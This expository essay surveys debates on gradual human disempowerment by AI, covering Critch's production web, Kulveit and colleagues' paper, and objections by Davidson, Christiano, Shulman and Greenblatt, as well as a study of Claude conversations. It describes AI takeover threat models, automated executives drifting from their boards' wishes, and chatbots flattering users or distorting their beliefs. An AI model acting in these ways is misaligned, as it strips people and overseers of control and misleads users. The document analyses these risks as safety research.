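5. Goods become very cheap. Even the companies' own boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content, and nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered.
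6. People eventually realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival. By then they depend on the companies' facilities, which are too well defended to shut down. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live.

In Critch's second version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose importance. Every version ends the same way because competition rewards faster production no matter who provides it.

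Nobody in the story wants people to die out, and nobody directs the companies. A software firm that refused to sell the management tool would lose its customers to a rival, much as a herdsman in Hardin's example would leave more grass for the others if he kept his cow at home. So no company is in control by the prevention test. A government might be, if it were powerful enough to make other countries accept its rules.

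The three versions illustrate the idea, but they are not evidence that real competition is so hard to divert, since Critch chose the endings. The story requires that governments never agree on common rules and that the companies can eventually do without human customers. It also involves AI systems with bad goals, because training has given the companies' software objectives that nobody can read and that turn out to be incompatible with human survival. No single system in the story plots a takeover, but the story doesn't show that well-behaved AI would lead to the same result.

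Critch says that one could blame the outcome on many agents who each played a part or on competitive pressure, and that both descriptions can be true. The remedy for the first is to make sure that every agent strongly prefers not to push people aside, and the remedy for the second is to reduce the pressure to a tolerable level. He thinks both are probably necessary.

### The influence that comes from being useful

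*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an account that doesn't depend on any one scenario. Gradual disempowerment means that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, without any AI system seizing power. The paper makes six claims.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
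2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system makes trouble in the others worse.
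6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could become unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

The second claim is the most original. People have explicit influence through their votes and purchases. They also have implicit influence because they are useful as workers, taxpayers or soldiers, even if they never think about it. A dictator who holds no elections still needs healthy workers, officials who turn up and soldiers who obey. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who knows this has a reason to avoid provoking protests.

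If a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on people's work, a general strike that halves the work people do would cost it 40 per cent of its revenue. If AI did most of the work and only 10 per cent of revenue came from taxes on people's work, the same strike would cost it 5 per cent. People would have the same right to strike, but using it would achieve much less. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, where governments depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

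Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, so companies mostly produce what people want to buy. But most people can buy things only because they earn wages. If AI does their jobs and nobody redistributes the income, they lose their influence as customers as well as workers. They could start losing it before AI is good enough to replace them, because students and employers have less reason to invest in skills that they expect AI to take over.

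Ideas have needed living people to spread them, which has limited how harmful a culture can become. A belief that ruins every community that adopts it tends to disappear with those communities. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas would weaken this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, occasionally hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted these conversations online, the posts became training material for later models, and models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

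In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people have plenty of money and entertainment but decide less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they can't meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The paper treats even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer use the world's resources for its own ends.

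People can use AI a great deal without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A hospital may be unable to work without its scheduling software, but its managers still have power over the software if they can change supplier.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a related idea called accumulative risk. In her scenario, manipulation, security breaches, surveillance and economic disruption slowly weaken society until a shock sets off an irreversible collapse. The institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe could instead keep running smoothly while no longer serving people.

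### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence the economy, the state and culture have on each other can do harm as well as keep each of them in check. Voters can tell a government to tax AI companies, for example, but companies can also use their money to influence laws and public attitudes, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies have similar reasons to resist regulation.

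Using one system to repair another can also leave people more exposed. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people don't starve when their jobs disappear. But they then depend for their living on a state that no longer depends on their work, and their influence rests on the government's remaining willingness to listen to them. A country that limits AI to protect its citizens' influence gives up some growth and may fall behind. The strongest economies would then be the ones whose people have the least say.

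Losses that reinforce each other don't always grow without limit. Suppose that each point of economic influence that people lose costs them *a* points of political influence, and each point of political influence costs them *b* further points of economic influence. An initial loss of one point then grows to

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*)

as long as *ab* is less than 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is 1.3 points, so the feedback hardly matters. If both are 0.9, it is 5.3 points. If *ab* is 1 or more, the loss continues until nothing is left. The model of chatbots and their users had a similar threshold. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that *a* and *b* are greater than zero, but nobody has measured them, and the size of the danger depends on them.

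Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one researcher's judgement, and there are no past cases to check it against.

### Who would own the wealth

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, disputes the economic part of the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but notes that people own the computers, factories and shares today. If AI systems earn nothing, all the income goes to these human owners. If AI systems earn wages, companies can copy them so cheaply that their pay might fall to what it costs to run them, leaving them nothing to save. Governments could also tax their earnings.

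On this view, a small part of humanity would become extremely rich and most of the rest would lose their economic power. Davidson considers this a serious danger, but classes it as some people gaining too much power rather than everyone losing it. Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, also expects concentrated ownership of capital to bring a worrying concentration of political and military power. One cause of concentrated ownership he discusses is that larger funds grow faster than small ones because they can hire better managers and choose from more investments.

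It therefore matters a great deal whether AI systems could own capital themselves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers an economy in which people and AI systems both accumulate capital, and finds that people's share gradually shrinks towards zero, even if the AI systems respect people's property. Suppose people own 99 per cent of all capital, AI systems own 1 per cent, and all capital earns 10 per cent a year. If people spend half of what they earn and AI systems reinvest everything, people's capital grows by 5 per cent a year and the AI systems' capital by 10 per cent, so people's share falls every year.

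| Years from the start | People's share of all capital | People's capital, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 91% | 11 times as much |
| 100 | 49% | 130 times as much |
| 200 | 1% | 17,000 times as much |

People in this example become extremely rich but end up owning almost none of the economy. A tax could prevent their share from shrinking. If governments took half of the AI systems' income and gave it to people to spend, people's capital and the AI systems' capital would both grow at 5 per cent a year, and people would keep their 99 per cent share. But governments would still have to act for people after two centuries of having less and less need to do so.

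Davidson's objection is strong, because Kulveit and colleagues say little about how AI systems would come to own anything. He adds that competition wouldn't force people to give up ownership. An investor can let AI manage her money without supervision and still own it.

Owning something on paper may not be enough to control it, however. The British government collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. In *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, Millidge argues that owning capital does not secure power during rapid technological change. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages but lost power to entrepreneurs. This shows that owners can lose power to other people, but not that they would lose it to AI.

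Davidson makes a similar argument about culture and the state. People with money will decide what sells, even if AI produces most of what people read and watch. Even if governments stop caring about ordinary citizens, the leaders of a few powerful countries and AI companies would still be in charge, and they have strong reasons to keep their power. He guesses that everyone being disempowered while AI does what its developers want is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with bad goals. Whether aligned AI advisers would warn these leaders in time is disputed.

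He also tried to construct the most convincing version of the threat and found it more persuasive than he had expected. In this version, about 20 leading AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. AI systems that partly pursue goals of their own, without seeking power, are good for business. People who use them get ahead of their neighbours and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that AI systems deserve resources of their own or that the distant future doesn't matter. Most people come to prefer AI that plays down the danger. Those who see what is happening use AI less on principle, so their share of the world's wealth shrinks. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, reinforced by the beliefs that justify it, in which everyone gains relative to someone else but humanity as a whole loses.

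Even if Davidson is right, most people would lose their influence. The main difference from the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which nobody could stop the process, is that a few dozen owners and officials would together have enough power to stop it, and one of them might be able to do so alone.

Davidson thinks a slow process is less urgent than a sudden one, because people will understand it better once it has begun and will have AI to help them respond. But the northern cod also declined slowly, and people failed to save them despite having good advice.

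He and some others also question whether handing over decisions is bad in itself. He thinks AI that was wiser than people and shared their aims might govern better than they do. A reader of Millidge's essay went further, arguing that AI systems might deserve to inherit the future as much as human children do, so a peaceful handover would be no great loss. These disagreements about what is valuable don't affect whether the process could happen without anyone choosing it.

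### People who fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the societies in their accounts slide towards catastrophe with little opposition. Real people, he says, notice what is happening to them, blame somebody and organise. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. A more recent example is the 2023 strike by Hollywood writers, who demanded rules on the use of AI.

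American voters provided another example of resistance in November 2026, when they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. CNBC counted 41 of these measures in ten states. Voters complained mostly about electricity bills, water and air pollution, not about humanity's loss of influence, but their resistance could still slow that loss.

When losses reinforce each other, resistance makes each round smaller. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, the total loss is 5.3 points, but if people undo half of each further loss, it is 1.7. Jedlička also doubts that the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter rules and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls its companies, so AI will probably spread at different speeds and with different effects.

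The paper he criticises treats people as somewhat less passive than he suggests. Kulveit and colleagues propose countering the loss of human influence with taxes on AI revenue, compulsory human oversight and social norms against overly independent AI. They also say resistance might weaken, because AI could help governments predict and suppress protests, and because strikers lose their leverage once machines can replace them. The Hollywood writers could stop production because the studios still needed scripts from people.

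The historical examples are also inconclusive. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. He says that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, that governments might suppress a large revolt and so strengthen the existing order, and that the future could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. His argument makes a smooth, unopposed decline in human influence seem less likely, but it doesn't show whether resistance would succeed.

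The timing of resistance may matter more than whether it happens. People who organise while employers, armies and tax offices still rely on them have much more power than people who wait until those institutions no longer need them. This limits Davidson's argument for dealing with the problem later.

### Signs in how people use chatbots

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment on a much smaller scale, in 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

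In this study, a conversation disempowers people to the extent that it gives them false beliefs, leads them to make value judgements that aren't really their own, or gets them to act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. A version of Claude rated each conversation on a scale from none to severe, and more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

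| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user's beliefs really had become distorted | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

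In some of the worst conversations, Claude assured people that they were prophets or that strangers were spying on them. In others, it wrote all of a user's messages in a romance, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait before replying. Some users later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them. The rates are low, but for a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076 per cent would be 76,000 conversations a day.

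The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users gave these potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Because developers often train models on users' approval, this is a small example of the fourth claim in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

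The study's low rates of bad advice are weak evidence against the larger danger of gradual disempowerment, because a person whose chatbot gives her excellent advice still loses influence if no employer needs her and her government can ignore her. Higher rates would also be weak evidence that it is happening. It would help to know how often friends, horoscopes and websites have the same effects as chatbots on similar people.

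### The falling share of income that goes to workers

Income statistics relate more directly to the theory. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the share of US output paid to labour had stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. Figures published since then measure different things, so the sharp fall they seem to show may not be real.

| Measure | Earlier level | Third quarter of 2026 |
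|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay and benefits, as a share of gross domestic income | about 58% in 1970 | 49.6% |
| Labour's share of output in businesses other than farms | 66.2% in late 1960 | 53.0% |

The figures in the top row come from Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, which reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which employees receive less than half of the country's income. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn from their work, but the 60 per cent figure includes an estimate of it, so comparing 60 per cent with 49.6 per cent would exaggerate the fall.

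For the business measure, the 1960 figure comes from *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026), and the latest comes from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The latest figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. These figures can change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a figure for the previous quarter slightly below the latest one, so the bureau must since have revised it upwards. Both measures have fallen for decades, so labour's share was already less stable than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests before AI could have affected it.

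Economists disagree about why the employee share has fallen. It began to fall in the 1970s and fell faster in the 2000s, long before chatbots. Hindustan Times lists several possible causes, including cheaper computers, imports from countries such as China, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of a few very profitable companies. Part of the fall is due to bookkeeping, because many partners in law firms and hedge funds are now paid in a form that counts as profit. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis thinks AI could already be contributing, since it can do some of the tasks of highly paid workers. The AI boom also raises the profits of technology companies, which employ few people. Google's parent company made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff.

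The recent fall in workers' share fits Davidson's account at least as well as the one he criticises. Pre-tax corporate profits reached a record 13.2 per cent of domestic income, up from 9 per cent in the year before the pandemic, and those profits belong to shareholders, who are mostly people or funds that invest for them. Resistance of the kind Jedlička expects may also follow. Jason Draho, of the bank UBS, told the newspaper that political pushback will begin if workers' share keeps dropping sharply.

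Falling wages are an early step in both accounts, so they can't show which account is right. Kulveit and colleagues suggest more useful measures, including the share of output that goes to AI rather than to labour or capital, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends without supervision. If Davidson is right, human owners should keep control of the money even when hardly anyone earns a wage.

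## The dispute over whether aligned AI would prevent it

Some researchers conclude that a catastrophe like the production web or gradual disempowerment could occur only if the AI were at fault. An intent-aligned AI system tries to do what its user or owner wants. They reason that hardly anyone wants to die or lose everything they have, so an aligned system that saw such a catastrophe coming would try to prevent it.

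The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody with power over the process wants the catastrophe.
2. AI systems capable enough to run companies and governments can also see it coming.
3. If they are aligned and truthful, they tell the people they work for.
4. Those people change course. Where this works only if others do the same, the AI systems help them reach an agreement and keep it.
5. A catastrophe that nobody wants therefore needs AI that misses the danger, hides it or ignores what its owners want.

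Canada's fisheries minister received honest advice about the cod from 1989 and mostly didn't follow it. But his scientists could only advise him, while AI advisers might also negotiate with everyone else involved. Critics mostly dispute the third and fourth steps.

### The automated chief executive

Much of the argument dates from 2021, when several AI researchers debated Andrew Critch in the comments under *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the post that introduced the production web. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, asked which decisions in the story an aligned system would make. He thought an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but he could not see when it would turn its resources against its own shareholders. If food and oxygen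 ran short, he argued, it would work as hard to secure them as to build factories. If the board was unsure whether the company still served people, an aligned chief executive could sit down with them and explain.

Critch answered that the board might have given up those conversations. In his scenario, the automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, and its rivals are cutting theirs, so the board tells the chief executive to act without them. Even if it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach a deal. Critch pointed to antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

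Christiano replied that this chief executive is plainly misaligned. He wrote that alignment research tries to prevent exactly this kind of failure, where the executive keeps owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want. He said the same of taking people's property and not giving it back when they ask.

Critch is more convincing about how the scenario begins, because a board can knowingly give up some control to keep pace with its rivals, and a system that obeys is doing what its owner asked. For the ending, Christiano has the better argument. A board that lets its company move faster has not agreed to let it use up the oxygen, and a system that cared what the board wanted would know that. Critch's account is weakest in the middle, where many small concessions have to add up to a disaster without any system doing something its owner would obviously forbid.

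One reader suggested that the two men had different ideas of how hard a check-in would be. If a small team could do a check-in in a couple of days, a system that drifted without them would be only slightly misaligned, and a law requiring every company to do them might be enough. If each check-in took a large fraction of the human effort spent training the system, the system would be badly misaligned from the start.

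Another commenter questioned whether companies try to benefit their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the air its shareholders breathe, or by ruining a rival whose shares they also own. An AI system that faithfully pursued the share price could therefore harm the shareholders. Christiano's argument works only for AI that serves the shareholders themselves rather than the share price.

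### Almost aligned

Critch also objected to dividing systems into aligned and misaligned. He thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating a number very close to 1 as if it were 1. Multiplying 1 by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is practically zero.

If AI systems made a million decisions, each with a 99.99 per cent chance of being acceptable, about 100 would go wrong. If a single bad decision were enough to cause a catastrophe, and the mistakes were independent of one another, a catastrophe would be almost certain.

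Neither condition is likely to hold exactly. Copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, and if all million decisions succeeded or failed together, the chance of no errors would be 99.99 per cent. People can also reverse many mistakes. If they caught and corrected 99 per cent of them, independently, the chance of getting through a million decisions without a lasting error would be 37 per cent. If they corrected 99.9 per cent, it would be 90 per cent. The calculation is a good reason not to rely on "almost aligned" AI, but the size of the danger depends on how many errors are irreversible.

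Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and thought this supported his side. He argued that the AI systems in the story know they could do much better for their owners but don't care. In his view, the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the systems are misaligned.

### What it costs to keep serving people

Critch's deeper worry was that companies that aimed only to acquire more resources would outcompete companies that also cared about human lives. Christiano thought they would win only very slowly. He imagined an economy in which the average owner saves and reinvests 99 per cent of income while he himself saves 95 per cent. He wrote that his share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

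The loss is smaller than that if wealth grows in proportion to saving. When the economy grows by a factor *G*, the wealth of someone who saves a share *s* grows by a factor *G*^(*s*/0.99), so the person's share of the economy is multiplied by

*G*^(*s*/0.99 − 1).

With *G* = 10,000 and *s* = 0.95, Christiano would keep about 69 per cent of his original share, and the economy would have to grow about 28 million-fold before he lost half of it. The correction strengthens his argument, but the result depends heavily on how much people save.

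| Share of income saved | Part of the original share of the economy kept | Wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300 times |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10 times |

Christiano put the world's current savings rate at about 25 per cent. People who kept saving at that rate while everyone else saved 99 per cent would become ten times richer but lose almost all of their influence. He expects people to save far more than 25 per cent as they get richer, because they would need only a small part of a vastly larger income to stay safe and live as well as they do today. He also noted that taxes usually move far more money from high savers to low savers than differences in savings rates move the other way.

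Critch agreed that supporting people would eventually cost very little. He worried about the early years of a race, when a small lead might threaten a rival. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. Some businesses within A begin to put efficiency ahead of those values, too gradually to alarm the leaders of either side. A pulls ahead, and B allows the same change to keep up. Critch added that groups with one simple aim, such as producing more, may cooperate more easily than groups with many complicated aims. The production-minded businesses in both cultures could then work together better than the cultures themselves.

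Christiano asked for a concrete case. Suppose America and China both have widget industries. An American firm that freely shared its methods with Chinese firms would lose business to them, so competition would eliminate it. A firm that sold its methods at a good price would survive, but the sale would also benefit America. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But that is an ordinary good deal that also benefits their owners. Critch doesn't explain why production-minded businesses would cooperate against the people they work for.

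### A few great powers

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, thought governments would stop the production web even if companies could not. He pointed out that in 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined economy of more than $40 trillion, and China had one of more than $14 trillion. Control of the AI and computer industries was even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill everyone, including the leaders.

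A handful of governments could then force a slowdown. Shulman thought they would treat the problem like nuclear war, which they have avoided, rather than like climate change, where each country bears only part of the harm it causes. His comparison works well for a danger that is certain and close, but less well for one that leaders expect to survive. The governments of 1914 were also few and powerful and had discussed the danger of a general war, but some thought the risk worth taking.

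Shulman said that AI could undermine his argument if it let small firms and countries match the great powers before anyone could block them. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* discusses this danger and expresses the hope that the first people to talk to a superhuman AI would recognise it, declare a worldwide halt to further development, share the benefits widely and use their AI to enforce the halt. Fewer parties would then have to agree, but the people who controlled that AI would have enormous power over everyone else.

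Critch asked Shulman for a probability and offered his own. He put the chance at 10 per cent or more that this century would see a race to the bottom, in which two or more cultures would gradually give up control over their technology and its safety until people died out against their will. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at no more than about 3 per cent. Both figures were lower than he would have given three years earlier, because computer scientists had begun to discuss the dangers more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. In 2024 he estimated a 50 per cent chance of a gradual loss of control ending in extinction. This is much higher than 10 per cent, though the earlier figure was only a lower limit.

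Shulman also thought that AI from several companies or countries might escape control together, but he expected this to happen because competition had led people to use AI that was not properly aligned. He thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk. The two could agree on how likely the disaster was and still disagree about whether alignment would prevent it.

### Overconfident military advisers

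Another commenter offered Shulman a story in which nobody lies and nobody knowingly takes a huge risk. Two governments hand most military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe to be excellent strategists. The systems recommend automatic threats of retaliation and sincerely explain why these will keep the peace. Something triggers the retaliation, and people don't stop the fighting, either because it moves too fast or because each government thinks its best chance is to leave its AI in charge. The systems fight on until civilisation can't recover.

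Shulman found it implausible that governments would irrevocably hand over so much power to such incompetent systems, because an AI powerful enough to control nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a disaster. The commenter replied that leaders might see a system do well at many other tasks and assume it was equally good at this one, especially if they were in a hurry. Governments have trusted overconfident military staffs before.

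This is the best counterexample in the exchange, because the systems have good intentions but poor judgement in one area. It shows that intent alignment alone is not enough, since the second step of the argument is about ability. It does not refute Shulman's claim about AI that is both aligned and able to forecast accurately. Governments would have to test their systems' judgement in war separately, and they can't run a real nuclear crisis to do so.

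### Letting AI design the cooperation

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, accepted that competing AI systems might fall into a tragedy of the commons. But she argued that if each system served its own user well, people could leave the systems to work out how to cooperate. Even an uncooperative system would have a reason to redesign itself to cooperate if it saw a small chance that the others would do the same. She found this plausible but thought it needed more research.

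The prisoner's dilemma with the armed robbers shows when this works. Suppose an AI system can redesign itself to stay silent if it recognises that its partner has made the same change, and to confess otherwise. If the partner has made the change, each serves two years instead of five. If not, both confess and still serve five years. Since the change never leaves the system worse off, even a tiny chance that the partner has made it too is enough to make it worthwhile.

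This depends on recognising the partner correctly. Let *p* be the chance that the partner has redesigned itself, and *e* the chance that an ordinary system can pass itself off as a redesigned one. A redesigned system that falls for the trick serves ten years, and the impostor goes free. A system that stays ordinary and doesn't try the trick itself always serves five years. If redesigned systems always recognise each other, making the change therefore saves on average

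3*p* − 5*e*(1 − *p*) years.

Cooperation is worthwhile only if *e* is less than 0.6*p*/(1 − *p*), where *e* is how often impostors succeed and *p* is the share of systems that have changed. Impostors must succeed less than about 0.6 per cent of the time if one system in a hundred has changed, but the limit rises to 60 per cent if half have. Cooperation is therefore hardest to start when few systems cooperate, which is when Kosoy's argument is most needed.

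Checking a rival's AI could be very difficult. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a case in which one country's AI would have to examine all the code and training data of another country's AI to be sure that nothing was hidden. The second country would refuse because it could not be sure that the visiting AI would keep its secrets. Each country would need to trust the other's AI before checking it. Even with perfect verification, private information can block worthwhile deals between excellent bargainers.

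### Davidson's truthful assistants

Tom Davidson applied the adviser argument to gradual disempowerment. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries. If engineers have solved alignment, these people can have superhuman AI assistants that tell them the truth, including that their present course leads to catastrophe. They deal with each other repeatedly, so cooperation can be stable even if they face a prisoner's dilemma. Davidson found it hard to see what would make them compete so fiercely that they all lost power.

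This is the main reason he guesses that such an outcome is only about a tenth as likely as the dangers that worry him more. The guess is relative, so it does not make the outcome negligible. If those dangers had a 20 per cent chance, this outcome would have about a 2 per cent chance.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for the years that gradual disempowerment takes. Companies would set millions of AI systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. Systems aligned enough to make progress would produce better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If the systems were too misaligned for that, the work would stall or they would sabotage it. He therefore expects AI to end up either very well aligned or dangerously misaligned.

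An error in an AI system's goals could shrink or grow quickly over successive generations. If the goals start 10 per cent off target and each generation halves the previous one's error, the error falls to 0.3 per cent after five generations. If each generation instead increases the error by half, it reaches 76 per cent. The error would stay near 10 per cent only if new difficulties appeared about as fast as the systems solved old ones. Davidson admits that this could happen, since aligning AI may become harder as AI becomes more capable and its work more complicated.

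He also admits that companies might be able to make truthful AI and choose not to. Customers may prefer assistants that flatter them. The study of Claude conversations offers slight evidence of this, since users gave potentially harmful conversations more approval than average. A company may also not want its product to warn people that it is dangerous. Davidson still expects the people at the top to get truthful advice, because AI has to be accurate on questions that people can check, employees have good reasons to want the truth, and companies could keep an honest model for their own use.

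### Whether leaders would listen

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a similar case in forum discussions of *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expects people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running a company or government, and to reject any that would leave them powerless. They would not need to cooperate to do this, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their own power. He thinks hardly any of them would be careless enough to hand an organisation to an AI that served the organisation's mission instead of them.

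David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, thinks this overestimates how well institutions work. If AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to reach an informed decision will lose to one that doesn't. He also thinks the leaders who rise will be those who care most about short-term political survival and who feel powerful even as they hand over more decisions.

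An aligned system might help its owner build a successor that could be misaligned. In Krueger's example, the system tells its owner that it can build a successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, but that the successor will beat the competition if it is. An owner afraid of losing might accept. After seven such choices, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 48 per cent, even though no system had deceived anyone.

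Krueger reduced the problem to a contest between two teams, each made up of people and AI. The team with more power after a week survives. Team A asks its AI for as much power as possible. Team B asks for the same, but on condition that its people stay in charge. He expects Team A to win and its people to lose control.

Greenblatt argued that real contests need not have a single survivor. Even in one that did, B's AI could pursue power in exactly the same way as A's and let B's people decide later how to use it. Keeping those people alive would take only a tiny part of its resources, so B's chance of winning would remain close to 50 per cent.

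Greenblatt accepted that B would be worse off if nobody had solved alignment. Suppose B's lead over A is equally likely to be anything from three months behind to three months ahead, and B spends one month on safety. B then has a one in three chance of finishing first, because it must have started more than a month ahead. If the month gives it a 50 per cent chance of an aligned AI, it has a one in six chance of winning with its people in control. That is a third of its original chance of one in two, and the difficulty of alignment accounts for more of the drop than the delay does. Greenblatt also thinks B faces this delay only once, whereas Krueger expects safety to keep slowing organisations down, because they will always need to check that each new system is trustworthy.

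A third participant compared two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person for $5,000 and five AI workers for the other $5,000, while the second employs ten AI workers. If every worker produces the same amount, the first company produces 60 per cent as much as the second, and investors will prefer the second. Greenblatt agreed that everyone might soon be out of work, but denied that the second company's owners would lose control as a result. He thought they could cheaply support everyone else, since feeding the whole world takes about 1 per cent of world output.

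Greenblatt argues more persuasively that some people could keep control if AI does what they want. Most people should not find this very reassuring, as he said himself, because they would depend on the few who kept control. Krueger's strongest point is that before alignment is complete, leaders have to choose between speed and safety with systems they can't fully check.

### A representative for everyone

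One way to protect ordinary people would be to give each of them an AI representative that understood their interests and argued for them. Greenblatt considers this one of the best remedies, and *Gradual Disempowerment* also recommends it. But in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Jan Kulveit argues that this would not be enough, because companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and could afford better ones.

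Today a person who sues a large company faces better-paid lawyers, but the company still relies on human thinking, and a clever person can sometimes outwit it. Kulveit expects a cheap personal AI to lose to a top model with almost unlimited computing time. He also thinks AI removes one of the main weaknesses of large organisations, which is that they divide their thinking among many people who misunderstand each other, lose information and wait for decisions. AI systems built to work together could avoid much of this.

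Companies would still have an advantage over individuals if everyone's AI representatives were equally intelligent, because a company's systems can share plans and pursue one aim, while a million personal ones have a million different users to satisfy. *Worse Together* gives this some support. In its experiments, groups usually did better with one shared agent than with one for each user, although better instructions closed much of the gap. Kulveit concludes that people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. One reader proposed a government-run assembly in which every citizen had an equally capable AI representative. That would deal with the unequal budgets, but it would need a government willing to set up the assembly and obey it.

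Another of the paper's authors compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city. Some humans sincerely represent the monkeys, but other humans, companies and governments want the land. The representatives have less time to earn money, so they gradually become a small and weak interest group. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell the forest, and they go broke paying rent. The comparison explains how loyal representatives can lose, but it assumes that most of the humans owe the monkeys nothing. It fails if people own the AI systems on both sides, as Greenblatt and Davidson expect.

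Kulveit doubts that owners and leaders have as much control as this suggests. He thinks the head of a state or large company often serves the organisation more than directs it, in return for money and status. If a government's AI is aligned with the government as an institution, the people in office may end up approving whatever the AI proposes. If it is aligned with the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which other officials and citizens would resist. Davidson asked why officials would not notice that they were approving whatever the AI proposed and change its goals.

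Kulveit cites the British monarch as a leader without power. A reader objected that kings had not lost power quietly. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, his son James II lost his throne, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to those three. On this reading, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of influence. But it still shows that people can keep a title and an income after losing the power that went with them.

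### Where the two sides differ

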